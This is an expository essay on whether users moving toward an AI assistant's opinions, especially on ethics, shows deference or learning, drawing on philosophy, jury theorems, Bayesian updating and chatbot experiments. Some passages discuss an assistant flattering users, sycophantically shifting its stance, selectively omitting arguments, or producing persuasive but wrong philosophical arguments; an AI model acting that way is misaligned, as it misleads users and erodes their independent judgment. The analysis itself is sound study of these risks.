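# Convergence toward an AI assistant's opinions as a sign of deference

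## Why users and assistants come to agree

When a person discusses a question with an AI assistant, her opinion sometimes converges toward the assistant's, ending up closer to it than when they began. The assistant may have given her good reasons, or she may have deferred, adopting its conclusion because the assistant held it.

For example, a user rates her agreement with the claim that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering. On a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement), she gives it 40. She then discusses the claim with an assistant whose stance (the position it takes or leans toward, placed on the same scale) is 80. Afterward she rates the claim 55, so her shift, the later rating minus the earlier one, is 15 points.

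### Five explanations of one conversation

Perhaps she weighed good reasons. The assistant might have argued that pain is bad because of how it feels, so equal pain counts equally whatever the species. She tested this on the case of a dog and a child who each have a broken leg, and found the argument stronger than she had expected. She stopped at 55 because she still thinks humans suffer in ways most animals cannot, such as by dreading the week ahead.

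She may instead have adopted the assistant's conclusion, following its arguments loosely and mainly noticing its position. It had answered her other questions well, so she assumed it knew more than she did and moved her number toward the assistant's. Her 55 would then be a compromise between the two numbers.

She could also have reasoned well from arguments that the assistant had selected. Suppose it gave four arguments for the claim and one weak argument against it, but left out the argument that people may owe more to their own kind, as parents owe more to their own children. If she weighed all five correctly, she could sensibly end at 55, and a user who saw five different arguments might just as sensibly end at 30. Rechecking her reasoning would not reveal the fault, because it lies in what the assistant left out.

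The assistant may also have moved toward her. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with the user or say what the user wants to hear, and the assistant might have dropped from 80 to 60 in response to her objections. The gap between them would then have shrunk from 40 points to 5, with 20 of those 35 points coming from the assistant. This would not explain why her own rating rose, but it would affect what the rise means, since she may have come to accept a milder claim, such as that animal suffering matters a great deal, and recorded her agreement under the wording of the stronger one.

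The last possibility is that she would have moved anyway. People's moral ratings change by a fair amount even without a conversation. In *How stable are moral judgments*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked participants to rate what people should do in a series of sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several lives by harming one person. Participants rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later. On average, 49 percent of the ratings had changed, and in 14 percent of cases the participant accepted a judgment on one occasion but not on the other. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was .66, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. The researchers allow that some of this change may be measurement error, and a week is much longer than a chat. Still, it would not be surprising for a person to move from 40 to 55 without talking to an assistant.

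Random drift should not favour the assistant's side, so most of it should cancel out over many users. But twenty minutes spent thinking about animals might push most people the same way, whatever the assistant's stance, and that change would not cancel out. With only two ratings from one user, nobody can tell either kind of change from the assistant's influence.

A changed moral rating does not by itself show that any reasoning took place. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) compared the stability of judgments about sacrificial dilemmas with that of answers to two standard questionnaires on moral values, and found all three about equally stable. He could not easily explain the changes in people's judgments by their changing their minds in light of reasons.

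### Deference and learning from reasons

Deference is adopting a conclusion because the assistant holds it, without relying on one's own assessment of the reasons. Learning from reasons is changing one's view because of evidence or arguments one has assessed oneself. Suppose the assistant had given the user, who moved from 40 to 55, exactly the same arguments but had settled on 20 itself. If she had changed her view only because of the arguments, she would still have ended at 55, whereas if she had only deferred, she would have dropped below 40. In the actual conversation she would report 40 and then 55 either way, so those two numbers don't distinguish deference from learning.

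"Deference" and "learning" here describe how a user came to agree with an assistant, not whether the change was good. Deference can be sensible, as when travellers rely on a timetable, and an assistant's verdict may itself be evidence. A user who learns may still end up with a view no better than the old one, because a person can assess an argument herself and get it wrong.

Users can defer to an assistant and judge its arguments for themselves in the same conversation, and probably do both in most long ones. Suppose an assistant tells a user that fish have nerve endings that respond to injury, then argues that every creature in pain has an equal claim to relief. She is not a biologist, so she accepts the first statement on the assistant's word, but she weighs the second for herself. Her opinion changes because of both, and might not have changed if either had been missing.

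Trust can also affect how a user weighs an argument. A user who assumes that the assistant is usually right may look less hard for flaws in its argument, then sincerely report that the argument convinced her. This limits how much her own account can show about why she changed her mind. It is also risky to divide her 15 points into, for example, 9 for reasons and 6 for authority, because that assumes the two effects add up. An argument that would not have moved her at all in an anonymous leaflet may move her a good deal when it comes from a source she respects.

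By these definitions, the user who reasoned well from a one-sided selection of arguments learned from reasons. That description is fair, but the assistant still set the direction in which her opinion moved. So even proof that she did not defer would leave open whether the assistant had too much influence over her.

### Why ethics and philosophy are the hard case

When a question has a known answer, researchers can easily judge whether a user gained by moving toward the assistant's answer. If a user estimates that 40% of the Earth's surface is water, the assistant says 80%, and she moves to 55%, her error falls from 31 points to 16, since the true figure is about 71%. She has gained, whatever her reason for moving. With many such questions, including some that the assistant gets wrong, researchers can also see whether users follow it only when it is right or follow it regardless.

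The claim about animal suffering can't be checked against a measured figure. The user's rating of it improved if the claim deserves an 80 and got worse if it deserves a 20. If thoughtful people can rate it differently without anyone making a mistake, her rating got neither better nor worse.

Many questions can't be answered when someone asks them, but Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* explains why ethics is worse off than most subjects. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic, which makes Claude, but writes there in a personal capacity.) Nobody can check a ten-year forecast today, but people can grade the same forecaster on shorter or older forecasts. In philosophy, and especially in ethics, "you never get any empirical feedback of this kind". Researchers can record opinion instead. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) describes their first survey, in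 2009, which put 30 philosophical questions to 931 philosophers in 99 departments. Such a survey could place the user's 55 among the answers of professionals. Whether the professionals are right is a separate question, as Carlsmith says of any consensus.

One of his examples, whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs for medical experiments, is close to hers. He is not sure there is a single correct way to extend existing moral practice to that case. People may still care a great deal which way an AI extends it, because not every way matches their own reasoning. If he is right, the user's shift would be judged by her own way of thinking things through, and she may have no clear idea what that is.

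In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful. The blogger agrees that the answers to philosophical questions are "generally unverifiable" and that philosophers are very far from converging on them, but argues that people know many things they cannot verify, such as that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with every appearance of age. People also recognise good philosophy more easily than they produce it. If so, a user who cannot look up the answer to a question about animals may still be able to tell a good argument from a bad one. This would give her a partial check on the assistant's opinions, though its value depends heavily on how far that ability extends.

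### Tools for reflection, and Wei Dai's worry

For *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 professional philosophers in the United States. None thought the models of the time could reliably help with their serious thinking. The philosophers described the models as too neutral and detached, and also as servile and incurious. Ye and colleagues concluded that a useful tool would need initiative and something like a self, with memory, consistent beliefs and curiosity. It is reasonable for a philosopher to want this from a conversation partner, but such an assistant would have views of its own, to which users could defer.

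In *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, Noichl favors using AI to chart the positions people already hold. In a pilot, he used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to extract 6,059 distinct positions from 1,025 papers on the philosophy of artificial intelligence. The model scored each position from -1 (the author argued against it) to 1 (the author argued for it). A similar map of animal ethics would show users the positions around their own without giving a verdict, though its builder would still choose which papers to include.

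Bentham's Bulldog describes the most ambitious of these proposals. Philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. Developers would use the grades to build better systems, which would then grade the next generation, and the process would repeat. Each round depends on the graders' ability to judge philosophy that is better than their own.

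Wei Dai doubts that people have this ability to the degree required. Dai is a computer engineer who has long worked on cryptography and AI safety, and he has written for years about metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how anyone can tell when it goes well. Forethought's interview with him, *Could AI help solve philosophy*, discusses whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs on crucial questions about the long-run future.

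In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai compares AI philosophy to the image generators of a few years ago, which often drew hands with four or six fingers. Everyone could see the mistake, so developers got quick and easy feedback, and Dai later noted that the hands had got a lot better. He thinks philosophy lacks the features that made hands fixable. High-quality examples are scarce and slow to produce, nobody has a good explicit account of the principles, and it is hard to recognise how well an AI is doing. He fears that AIs will become very good at persuasion and that "humans won't know how to defend against bad but persuasive philosophical arguments".

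This can happen without anyone planning to manipulate the user. Dai has pointed out that an AI built to help, working on a moral question at the user's own request, could come up with an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. The user at 55 would have examined such an argument and found it good, because a sound argument and a persuasive bad one feel much the same to her.

One reply to Dai is that people have a safeguard, because they can check a quick moral intuition against slow explicit reasoning and feel confused when the two disagree. Dai grants this, but intuition and reasoning can fail in the same direction, as they do in wishful thinking, and he doubts the safeguard would hold against an AI that searches for persuasive arguments far harder than any human opponent could. He made a related argument, which would weaken the ladder from its lowest rung, in a January 2026 comment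 on Carlsmith's essay. He wrote that human evaluations do not look safe against superhuman optimisation, and that much of human philosophy must be wrong anyway, given how much people disagree.

Another objection, from a reader of Dai's post on hands, is that philosophy is only a special case, because AI systems may also learn to produce economic policies that look good but are not. Dai answered that people can probably recover from a bad economic policy, whereas a society that acts on bad philosophy might make its present values permanent. The user's case gives a smaller reason to single out philosophy. The effects of a bad policy eventually appear in prices and jobs, but nothing comparable would ever show her that 55 was a mistake.

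Her 15-point shift has three possible interpretations. One is that convergence toward an assistant is a warning sign of deference. Another is that it is a normal result of learning from a well-informed source. The third is that we should judge the assistant's influence by the process that moved her, regardless of where she ended up. To test these views, researchers can measure how far users move toward the assistant, assign its stance at random, separate its reasons from its verdict, and examine how varied people's views are afterwards.

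## The view that convergence is a warning sign

People who see a warning sign in the user's move from 40 to 55 have three separate arguments. Her new view may depend on which assistant she happened to open. If many users move toward the same assistant's opinions, their society may get worse at finding the truth. And people who often take their views from an assistant may lose the habit of forming beliefs for themselves. The first two arguments apply even to a user who weighed every reason carefully, so someone can see a warning sign in her move without claiming that she deferred.

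### Dependence on an accident

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who had grown up in a communist family in Montreal, had to choose between Harvard and Oxford for graduate work. As he recounted in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, one of his 1996 Gifford Lectures, he chose Oxford mostly because moving to Europe seemed more exciting than moving to Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to ask whether a claim was analytic (true just because of what its words mean, like "All bachelors are unmarried") or synthetic (true for some more substantial reason). In his second year he read an article by Willard Van Orman Quine, Harvard's leading philosopher, who denied that anyone could sort truths this way. Cohen did not want Quine to be right, but he worked hard through articles on both sides and decided that Quine's arguments were not good.

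People of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected the distinction, and Cohen couldn't believe this was a coincidence. In some sense, then, he believed in the distinction because he had studied at Oxford. That disturbed him, since having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound. If he kept the belief, he also had to believe that he had been lucky in his choice of university.

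He thought religion and politics worked the same way. Identical twins grow up apart, one as a devout Presbyterian and the other as a devout Catholic. When they meet at twenty, each already knows the other's arguments and has replies to them, but each also realises that she would probably hold her sister's faith if they had swapped homes. Cohen thought this should make it harder for them to go on as before. A person without a twin gets no comfort from that, because an imaginary twin with a plausible history raises the same problem. His reasoning has three premises:

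1. It is not rational to believe one thing rather than its rival when you know that you lack good reason to prefer it.
2. You lack good reason to prefer it when you cannot justifiably believe that your grounds are better than other people's grounds for the rival.
3. Many people who hold the beliefs of their upbringing can easily come to see that better grounds do not explain why they hold these beliefs and not the rival ones.

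It follows that those beliefs are irrational, though Cohen did not claim that people hold them for no reason. Both twins may have reflected well, and their grounds may explain what they have in common. Upbringing explains only the difference between them. Cohen made an exception for people who can point to better grounds. Someone raised to believe that the Earth is round need not worry that a flat-earth childhood would have taught him otherwise, because his evidence is overwhelming.

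Cohen was not sure that his argument was sound, and he discussed several possible objections. One is that each community knows the deeper case for its own view, so a believer really does have better grounds for her community's view. Cohen replied that this explains how intelligent people come to disagree, but doesn't help a believer who knows that the other side has an equally deep case that she hasn't seen. The political philosopher Brian Barry offered him another objection, in which two people see the same play and disagree about how good it is. Both have reasons, both admit that the reasons are inconclusive, and neither seems irrational. Cohen answered that each can comfortably stand firm if he thinks his own judgment is better, but he found it peculiar for them to keep disagreeing if both attribute the disagreement to their backgrounds.

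Other critics doubt that a belief's cause can undermine it this much. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory is both a cause of his belief and a ground for it. "You just believe that because you went to Oxford" names a cause that isn't a ground, but every belief has causes of that kind somewhere in its history. White argues that much of the force of such challenges comes from other considerations, such as the fact that able people disagree. Boot, in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, an essay with the same title as the lecture, goes further and argues that Cohen's argument is fallacious because of how it treats causes and reasons.

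Some philosophers reply instead that the same evidence can support more than one reasonable view. On this account, a person who learns that her education determined which of those views she holds has not learned that she reasoned badly. If she has met her own standards, she can keep her confidence. So can the Oxford student and perhaps the twins, though they must accept that the other side may be just as reasonable.

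Suppose the user who moved from 40 to 55 opened her assistant because it came with her phone, and a rival assistant that leans toward 20 on the same claim would have moved her to 30. She can't say that her assistant gave her better grounds, because she never heard the rival's. Her position is in one way weaker than Cohen's, since he had studied the opposing case closely and she spent twenty minutes. But it is much easier to fix, because she can open the other assistant the same evening, while Cohen could not go back and study at Harvard. If she hears the rival's best case and stays near 55, the accident explains her view much less well. If White is right, she had grounds for caution before she opened either assistant, because she could have known that thoughtful people disagree about animals. She also can't claim the round-earther's exception, since nobody can prove the claim about animal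 suffering as they can prove the shape of the Earth.

The argument also does not cover a case that most people who worry about convergence would find more alarming. If every assistant leaned toward 80, she would have ended near 55 whichever one she opened, and her view would no longer depend on an accident.

### Lost independence

Their alarm is based on the jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them true, and each voter has a 60% chance of picking the true one. With three voters, all three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, because any of the three could be the one who errs). So the majority is right 64.8% of the time, compared with 60% for a single voter. With eleven voters, the figure rises to about 75%.

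If 101 voters each have an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. This figure is the sum of the probabilities that exactly 51, 52 and so on up to 101 voters are right. The probability for exactly k voters is C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101−k), where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of 101. On average about 61 voters are right, and the number rarely falls below 51 by chance.

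If all 101 voters instead consult the same assistant, which is right 90% of the time, and adopt its answer, each voter's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%. But the majority is now right only when the assistant is, so its accuracy falls from 98% to 90%, and it makes about five times as many mistakes. Those mistakes are also harder to notice, because the voters are unanimous even when the assistant is wrong. Among independent voters, about 40 would typically have voted the other way and could have explained why.

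Even partial agreement can do harm. If only 20 of the 101 follow the assistant and the other 81 judge for themselves, the majority is right about 93% of the time. When the assistant is wrong, at least 51 of those 81 have to be right for the majority to be right, which happens only about a third of the time.

The group could also gain from using the same assistant. If all 101 people vote on their own judgment and then count the assistant's answer as five extra votes, the majority is right about 98.5% of the time, slightly more often than without the assistant. Five votes is roughly the right weight for a source that is right 90% of the time when each voter is right 60% of the time. The group does worse when people replace their own judgments with the assistant's before anyone counts the votes. Each person has a good reason to do this, since it makes her more likely to be right.

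The result depends on how accurate the voters are and how independent their mistakes are. If each is right 52% of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 66% of the time, and everyone would do better to follow the assistant. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Real voters read the same newspapers and grow up in the same cultures, so many of them make the same mistakes even without an assistant. The loss from 98% to 90% is therefore at the high end for a group like this, and a real group might lose less or even gain.

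The theorem also assumes that there is a true answer, so it is hard to apply to the claim about animal suffering. If the claim has a true rating that nobody can check, independent judgment may still help people find it, but nobody can tell whether each person is right 60% of the time or 40%. If it has no true rating, the majority can't be right or wrong, and the argument doesn't apply. A critic could still value a variety of moral views for other reasons, such as the arguments people have with one another.

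AI researchers have applied similar reasoning to shared systems. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025), a review of research on language models and diversity, cites work by Kleinberg and Raghavan on algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In complex systems, this can lower the overall quality of decisions even when the algorithm is the best one available.

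### Losing the habit of forming beliefs

Even if assistants were accurate and varied, their users might lose something by relying on them. A person who forms a belief herself practises weighing reasons, and she can usually explain and defend the result. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes how she might instead use an outside source to form, keep or revise a belief. The paper compares this with cognitive offloading, in which people use their surroundings to save mental effort, as when someone stores passwords on a computer. It considers belief offloading more serious because a belief guides what a person does, and because she is answerable for it in a way that she isn't for a password.

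An interaction counts as belief offloading when it meets three conditions, which they call uptake, formation and integration. Uptake means the person adopts the belief at least partly because of what the AI produced. Formation means she then reasons from it or acts on it. Integration means the belief lasts, and her later reasoning and actions stay in line with the AI's original suggestion. Their example is a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. It recommends Waitrose, a rather posh supermarket, and he keeps shopping there until other people, and eventually he himself, see him as posh. Left to his own values, he might have chosen the cheaper ALDI. If the chatbot had instead told him about the prices and quality at both stores and he had picked ALDI, he would have offloaded the search but not the decision.

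The user's two ratings can't show that she meets all of these conditions. Her move to 55 might count as uptake, if the assistant caused it. To find formation, a researcher would have to check whether she argued from her new view or changed what she ate, and to find integration he would have to come back months later. Guingrich and colleagues define belief offloading by all three conditions, but they also write that the earlier stages may already qualify and that offloading comes in degrees.

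The conditions have a bigger problem as a test for deference. A user who examined the assistant's arguments, found them good, stopped eating pork and still held her view a year later would meet all three. The assistant was a real cause of her belief, but she learned from reasons. Guingrich and colleagues come closer to describing deference when they distinguish offloading from delegation. A person who delegates asks the assistant to collect arguments for and against a policy and then decides for herself, while a person who offloads endorses the policy mainly because the assistant did. They point out that a person who offloads may still feel that she made up her own mind.

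Ghafouri (2025), in *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence*, tries to explain why people would do this so often. He calls the pattern AI-derivative epistemology. A person routinely leaves the gathering and judging of information to an AI system and mostly accepts what it returns, with small changes. In his model, she relies on the AI when

P(AI) × B − C(AI) > P(self) × B − C(self)

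Here B is the benefit of getting the task right, P is how likely she thinks success is with the AI or on her own, and C is the mental effort each option takes. Suppose B is 10, and she gives herself a 70% chance of success with an effort of 4, for a value of 3. She gives the AI only a 60% chance, but using it takes an effort of 0.5, so its value is 5.5. She relies on it even though she trusts her own judgment more. If this model is right, a person can defer to the assistant just to save effort, without much faith in it. People may be especially likely to defer on moral questions, because these take a lot of effort and a person rarely finds out that she got one wrong.

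Ghafouri adds that fluent answers make people think the AI is more reliable, that some users come to treat it as an oracle, and that a polished first draft discourages them from looking for another. He argues that training and tuning pull a model's answers toward the most probable ones, so people who rely on it get less variety than they would find for themselves. Unlike most writers on the subject, he also sees a benefit in this. When an AI puts specialised ideas from different fields into the same plain form, people can combine them more easily, and the variety of ideas across fields might grow even while it shrinks within each. He thinks the outcome depends on whether people passively accept the AI's output or question and recombine it.

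Sourati and colleagues fear that a feedback loop will narrow people's language first, and eventually their perspectives and ways of reasoning. Models learn from text that overrepresents English-speaking and better-off people, and they favour its common patterns. People then write and think with those models, and both people and later models learn from the resulting text.

The people who make this third argument have measured very little of it themselves. Guingrich and colleagues offer a conceptual analysis with no experiment. Ghafouri derives testable hypotheses, such as that people will follow an AI more often as a task gets harder, but does not test them. Sourati and colleagues review studies by many researchers, and most of the homogenisation they report is in what people write, which is easier to measure than what they believe. They acknowledge that the field lacks studies that follow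 users over time, which are needed to show that a habit has faded.

Some of the studies they cite do bear on practice. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) found that people who wrote essays with a language model remembered less than people who used other sources, while those who wrote unaided before turning to the model stayed more mentally engaged. Ghafouri cites an experiment by Kumar and colleagues (2025), in which participants who had brainstormed with ChatGPT later produced fewer and more similar ideas when they worked alone. Both findings fit the argument, but they concern essays and brainstorming over a short period, and a person might write worse essays without holding her moral views any less thoughtfully.

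### Anthropic's version of the worry

Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, raises these concerns too. In January 2026 it published a new constitution describing the character and values it wants Claude to have. Anthropic writes that Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage independent thinking. It also wants Claude to favour approaches that help people reason well over those that make them depend too much on AI or make their views more alike.

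Anthropic does not ask Claude to keep all its opinions to itself, and it doesn't treat all dependence as bad. It compares healthy reliance on an AI with reliance on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, which people trust without checking everything. In its account, such reliance is healthy if the source is reliable and people's trust would change if it stopped being so. This describes what the company intends and provides no evidence that users are losing their independence or that Claude behaves as Anthropic wants. It does show that a company with a commercial interest in people using its assistant considers the danger real enough to train against.

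### Teachers and textbooks

The strongest objection to all three arguments is that they would also count against good teachers and good textbooks. Cohen's own example was a university. A textbook that every student reads gives them all the same mistakes, and students take most of its contents on trust because they don't have time to check them. If the arguments imply that students should regret learning physics, the arguments are flawed.

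Part of the answer is Cohen's exception for people who can show that their grounds are better. Physics students can run some of the experiments, and other people have run the rest, so it matters little which book they learned physics from. The exception doesn't help with ethics, where neither a teacher nor an assistant can offer such proof.

Guingrich and colleagues reply that chatbots differ from books, the media and search engines because using one resembles a social encounter and because it tailors its answers to each user. These differences may well explain why an assistant would have more influence, but they don't show that the influence is worse. A good tutor also talks with her students and adapts to each of them, and people generally think this makes her a better teacher.

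A better reply is that the arguments do apply to teachers, but the damage is limited because a student usually has dozens of them, who disagree with one another and don't all make the same mistakes. Oxford and Harvard taught their students opposite things about analytic truth, so both views survived in philosophy even if each department was rather uniform. By contrast, as Guingrich and colleagues note, most people who use chatbots rely on ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, and a single update can change what millions of people hear. The loss of independence is therefore a more serious worry for assistants than for schools.

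The same reply does little to help the argument from accident, since having many teachers didn't stop Cohen's view from depending on where he studied. As for practice, schools make students work unaided in examinations and seminars, but nothing obliges the user of an assistant to do so. Still, if she writes out her own view of animal suffering and asks the assistant to attack it, she may get more practice than she would in a lecture hall.

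## The view that convergence is what learning looks like

Physics students start with different guesses about how heavy and light objects fall, and come to agree once they have watched the same experiments. People who see convergence as learning expect the same to happen when an assistant informs its users. If it gives many people the same good evidence, their opinions should end up closer together, and closer to the assistant's if it formed its opinion from that evidence.

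Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating confidence in response to evidence, mostly supports this view. Suppose one person thinks it 20% likely that fish feel pain, and another thinks it 70% likely. Both then learn of an experimental result that is 20 times more likely if fish feel pain than if they don't. Under the theorem, each should multiply their odds by 20. Odds of 20 to 80 become 400 to 80, a confidence of 83%, and odds of 70 to 30 become 1,400 to 30, or 98%. The gap between them shrinks from 50 percentage points to 15.

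Shared evidence can also push people apart for a while. The same result would take someone who started at 1% up to 17%, and someone who started at 50% up to 95%, so the gap between them would grow from 49 points to 78. A second result of the same strength would bring them to 80% and over 99%. Enough evidence brings people together, but only if they agree about how strongly it bears on the claim. They often don't agree about this on moral questions, where two people can accept the same facts about a pig's brain and still disagree about what people owe to pigs.

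### Whether conversations inform people

This view assumes that assistants inform people. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested this on political questions in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They first surveyed 2,499 adults just after the UK general election of July 2024. Among those who used chatbots, 32% had asked them about politics or current affairs, which the researchers estimate could be as many as 13% of eligible voters.

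They then ran an experiment in which 1,147 UK residents rated their agreement with 16 statements on a seven-point scale. Half the statements were true and half were false, and they covered climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each participant researched two of these topics, chosen at random, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or an internet search engine. Everyone then rated all the statements again. The two topics a participant had not researched served as a baseline for how much ratings change without research.

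Doing research increased people's belief in the true statements and reduced their belief in the false ones. The effect was 0.26 in the units of the statistical model, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.32. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was only 0.02, but its interval ran from −0.09 to 0.13, well beyond the range of −0.05 to 0.05 that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible. Chatbots may therefore have taught people about as well as search did, which is the conclusion in the title, but the data are also consistent with their having taught roughly a third less or half as much again. Chatbot users finished a little sooner, in 17.9 minutes on average compared with 19.8.

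The participants also came to agree more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones on the topics they researched. People who used search engines moved by almost the same amount as those who used chatbots, which makes the shift look less like the influence of a left-leaning assistant. On the learning view, both groups had come across the same facts. But the chatbots and the web pages may also lean the same way, since language models learn from large amounts of web text. The experiment cannot settle which explanation is right, because nobody knows how far a perfectly fair reader would have moved.

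In a second experiment, with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed some versions of GPT-4o to support whatever the participant already believed, and others to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction detectably changed what people learned. This is only weak evidence that the persuasion failed, because an assistant arguing for random sides would push some people toward the truth and others away from it, and these effects could cancel out on average.

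Other experiments had similar results. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, randomly assigned people in two nationally representative US surveys to ChatGPT, Google or no help, and asked about crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than those without help, and about as much as Google users. Ash, Galletta and Opocher, in *BallotBot*, gave some California voters a chatbot with access to the official guide to the November 2024 referendums, and others a conventional digital guide. The chatbot users were better at answering in-depth questions and less overconfident.

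These were mostly short sessions with models that are now old. AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* (2025), which summarizes the British study, warns that other research at the institute suggests models are getting more persuasive. The questions also had answers the researchers could check. Still, moral opinions depend partly on facts. The user who moved from 40 to 55 on animal suffering could have done so without changing her moral principles if she had learned that pigs were more easily distressed than she thought.

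### A verdict as evidence

There is a bolder version of this view, on which a user can sensibly move toward an assistant's opinion without hearing any reasons at all, because the opinion is itself evidence. Suppose a person is 40% confident in a claim. She asks a source that affirms 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and it affirms this one. Now imagine 100 claims in which she is 40% confident. If her confidence is well judged, 40 of them are true and 60 are false. The source will affirm 32 of the true ones and 12 of the false ones, so 32 of the 44 claims it affirms are true. Her confidence should therefore rise to about 73%:

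0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 0.73

If the source had denied the claim, her confidence should have fallen to about 14%, since 8 of the 56 claims it denies are true. She would be deferring in either case, and staying at 40% would be a mistake.

A further opinion adds more if it is independent. If a second source of the same quality, which makes its mistakes independently, affirms the claim, her confidence should rise to 91%. If the second source is a copy of the first, it should stay at 73%. A user who checks an assistant's answer by asking the same assistant in another window learns very little, for the same reason that the 101 voters with a shared adviser did worse than independent ones.

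If a user can weigh the assistant's arguments as well as it can, and it relied on nothing else, its verdict adds no evidence once she has heard them. In that case, changing her view once for the arguments and again for the verdict counts the same evidence twice. The verdict is still some evidence if the assistant knows things it didn't mention or is a better judge than she is.

### Unknown reliability and flattery

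The person in the example knows how reliable her source is, but a user rarely knows this about an AI assistant. The table shows where she should end up if she starts from 40%, depending on what she believes about the source.

| What she believes about the source | If it affirms the claim | If it denies the claim |
|---|---|---|
| It affirms 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones | 73% | 14% |
| It is equally likely to be that source or one that answers at random | 55% | 26% |
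| It is equally likely to be that source or one that gets things backwards, affirming 20% of true claims and 80% of false ones | 40% | 40% |
| Half the time it gives its honest verdict, and half the time it affirms the claim because she wants it to be true | 50% | 14% |

If the source may be answering at random, it affirms on average 65% of true claims and 35% of false ones, so its answers are weaker evidence. The resulting shift, from 40 to 55, happens to be the same as that of the user who talked about animal suffering. Her ratings measured agreement, which is not quite the same as probability, but a careful person who half trusts an assistant might shift by about that much on its word.

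An assistant that may tend toward the wrong answer is a greater problem in ethics than in other fields, because nothing would expose its errors. If it had absorbed a serious moral error from its training, it might be wrong in the same direction on many related questions. Someone who thinks the assistant is as likely to have this flaw as to be reliable should ignore its verdict.

Flattery weakens only the evidence from answers she wants to hear. If she wants the claim to be true and the assistant says it is, her confidence should rise only to 50%, since the assistant might have been trying to please her. If it denies the claim, her confidence should fall to 14%, just as it would if the assistant never flattered anyone. If the assistant always said what she wanted to hear, she would learn nothing from its answers.

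A flatterer can also earn trust it doesn't deserve. Suppose she thinks an assistant is equally likely to be the reliable source or to answer at random, and it agrees with a claim she is already 90% sure of. She should become more confident that it is reliable, since the reliable source would agree with such a claim 74% of the time and the random one only 50%. After five such agreements, she should be 88% confident that it is the reliable source. But an assistant that repeated her opinions would also agree with her each time, so if flattery is a real possibility, she should base her trust mainly on cases where she was wrong and the assistant was right.

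### The debate on moral testimony

Many philosophers find it odd to accept a moral claim on someone else's word, even when the source is reliable. Hills's *Moral Testimony* (2013) gives the example of someone wondering whether it is permissible to eat meat. He can take his friend's word that animals suffer, and he can discuss the moral question with her and judge what she tells him. But if she says only that eating meat is wrong, and he believes it because she said so, something seems off. McGrath's *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009) gave the problem its usual name. The puzzle is that if there is moral knowledge, and a reliable person can pass it on like any other knowledge, it is hard to see what could be wrong with accepting it.

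Hills argues that someone who only accepts the verdict that eating meat is wrong would gain knowledge without moral understanding. In her account, a person understands why it is wrong only if she can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, supply the reasons for the conclusion, and do the same for similar cases. Someone who only accepted a verdict about pigs would have no basis for judging whether it is wrong to eat lobsters. Hills also thinks understanding matters for morally worthy action, which means doing the right thing for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him to acts rightly, but his action lacks moral worth.

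McGrath herself gives a similar explanation in the abstract of an August 2026 talk, *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*. She argues that a person who purely defers cannot do the right thing for the reasons that make it right.

Enoch's *A defense of moral deference* (2014) argues that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, so deferring to a moral expert is sometimes required and even admirable. Suppose a man must decide tonight whether to tell his dying mother that his brother is in prison. He judges cases like this correctly 60% of the time, and his aunt 80%. If he relies on his own judgment instead of hers, he doubles his risk of wronging his mother, from 20% to 40%. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, finds Enoch's argument compelling and calls refusing to defer in such cases a kind of recklessness.

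Enoch still thinks that moral deference is fishy, and he traces this to emotion. On his account, moral judgments are closely tied to feelings, and these feelings should be about the particular thing that is good or bad, such as the mother's distress, rather than rightness in the abstract. He adds that people feel uneasy about any opaque evidence in ethics, including testimony. An assistant's bare verdict would also be opaque evidence.

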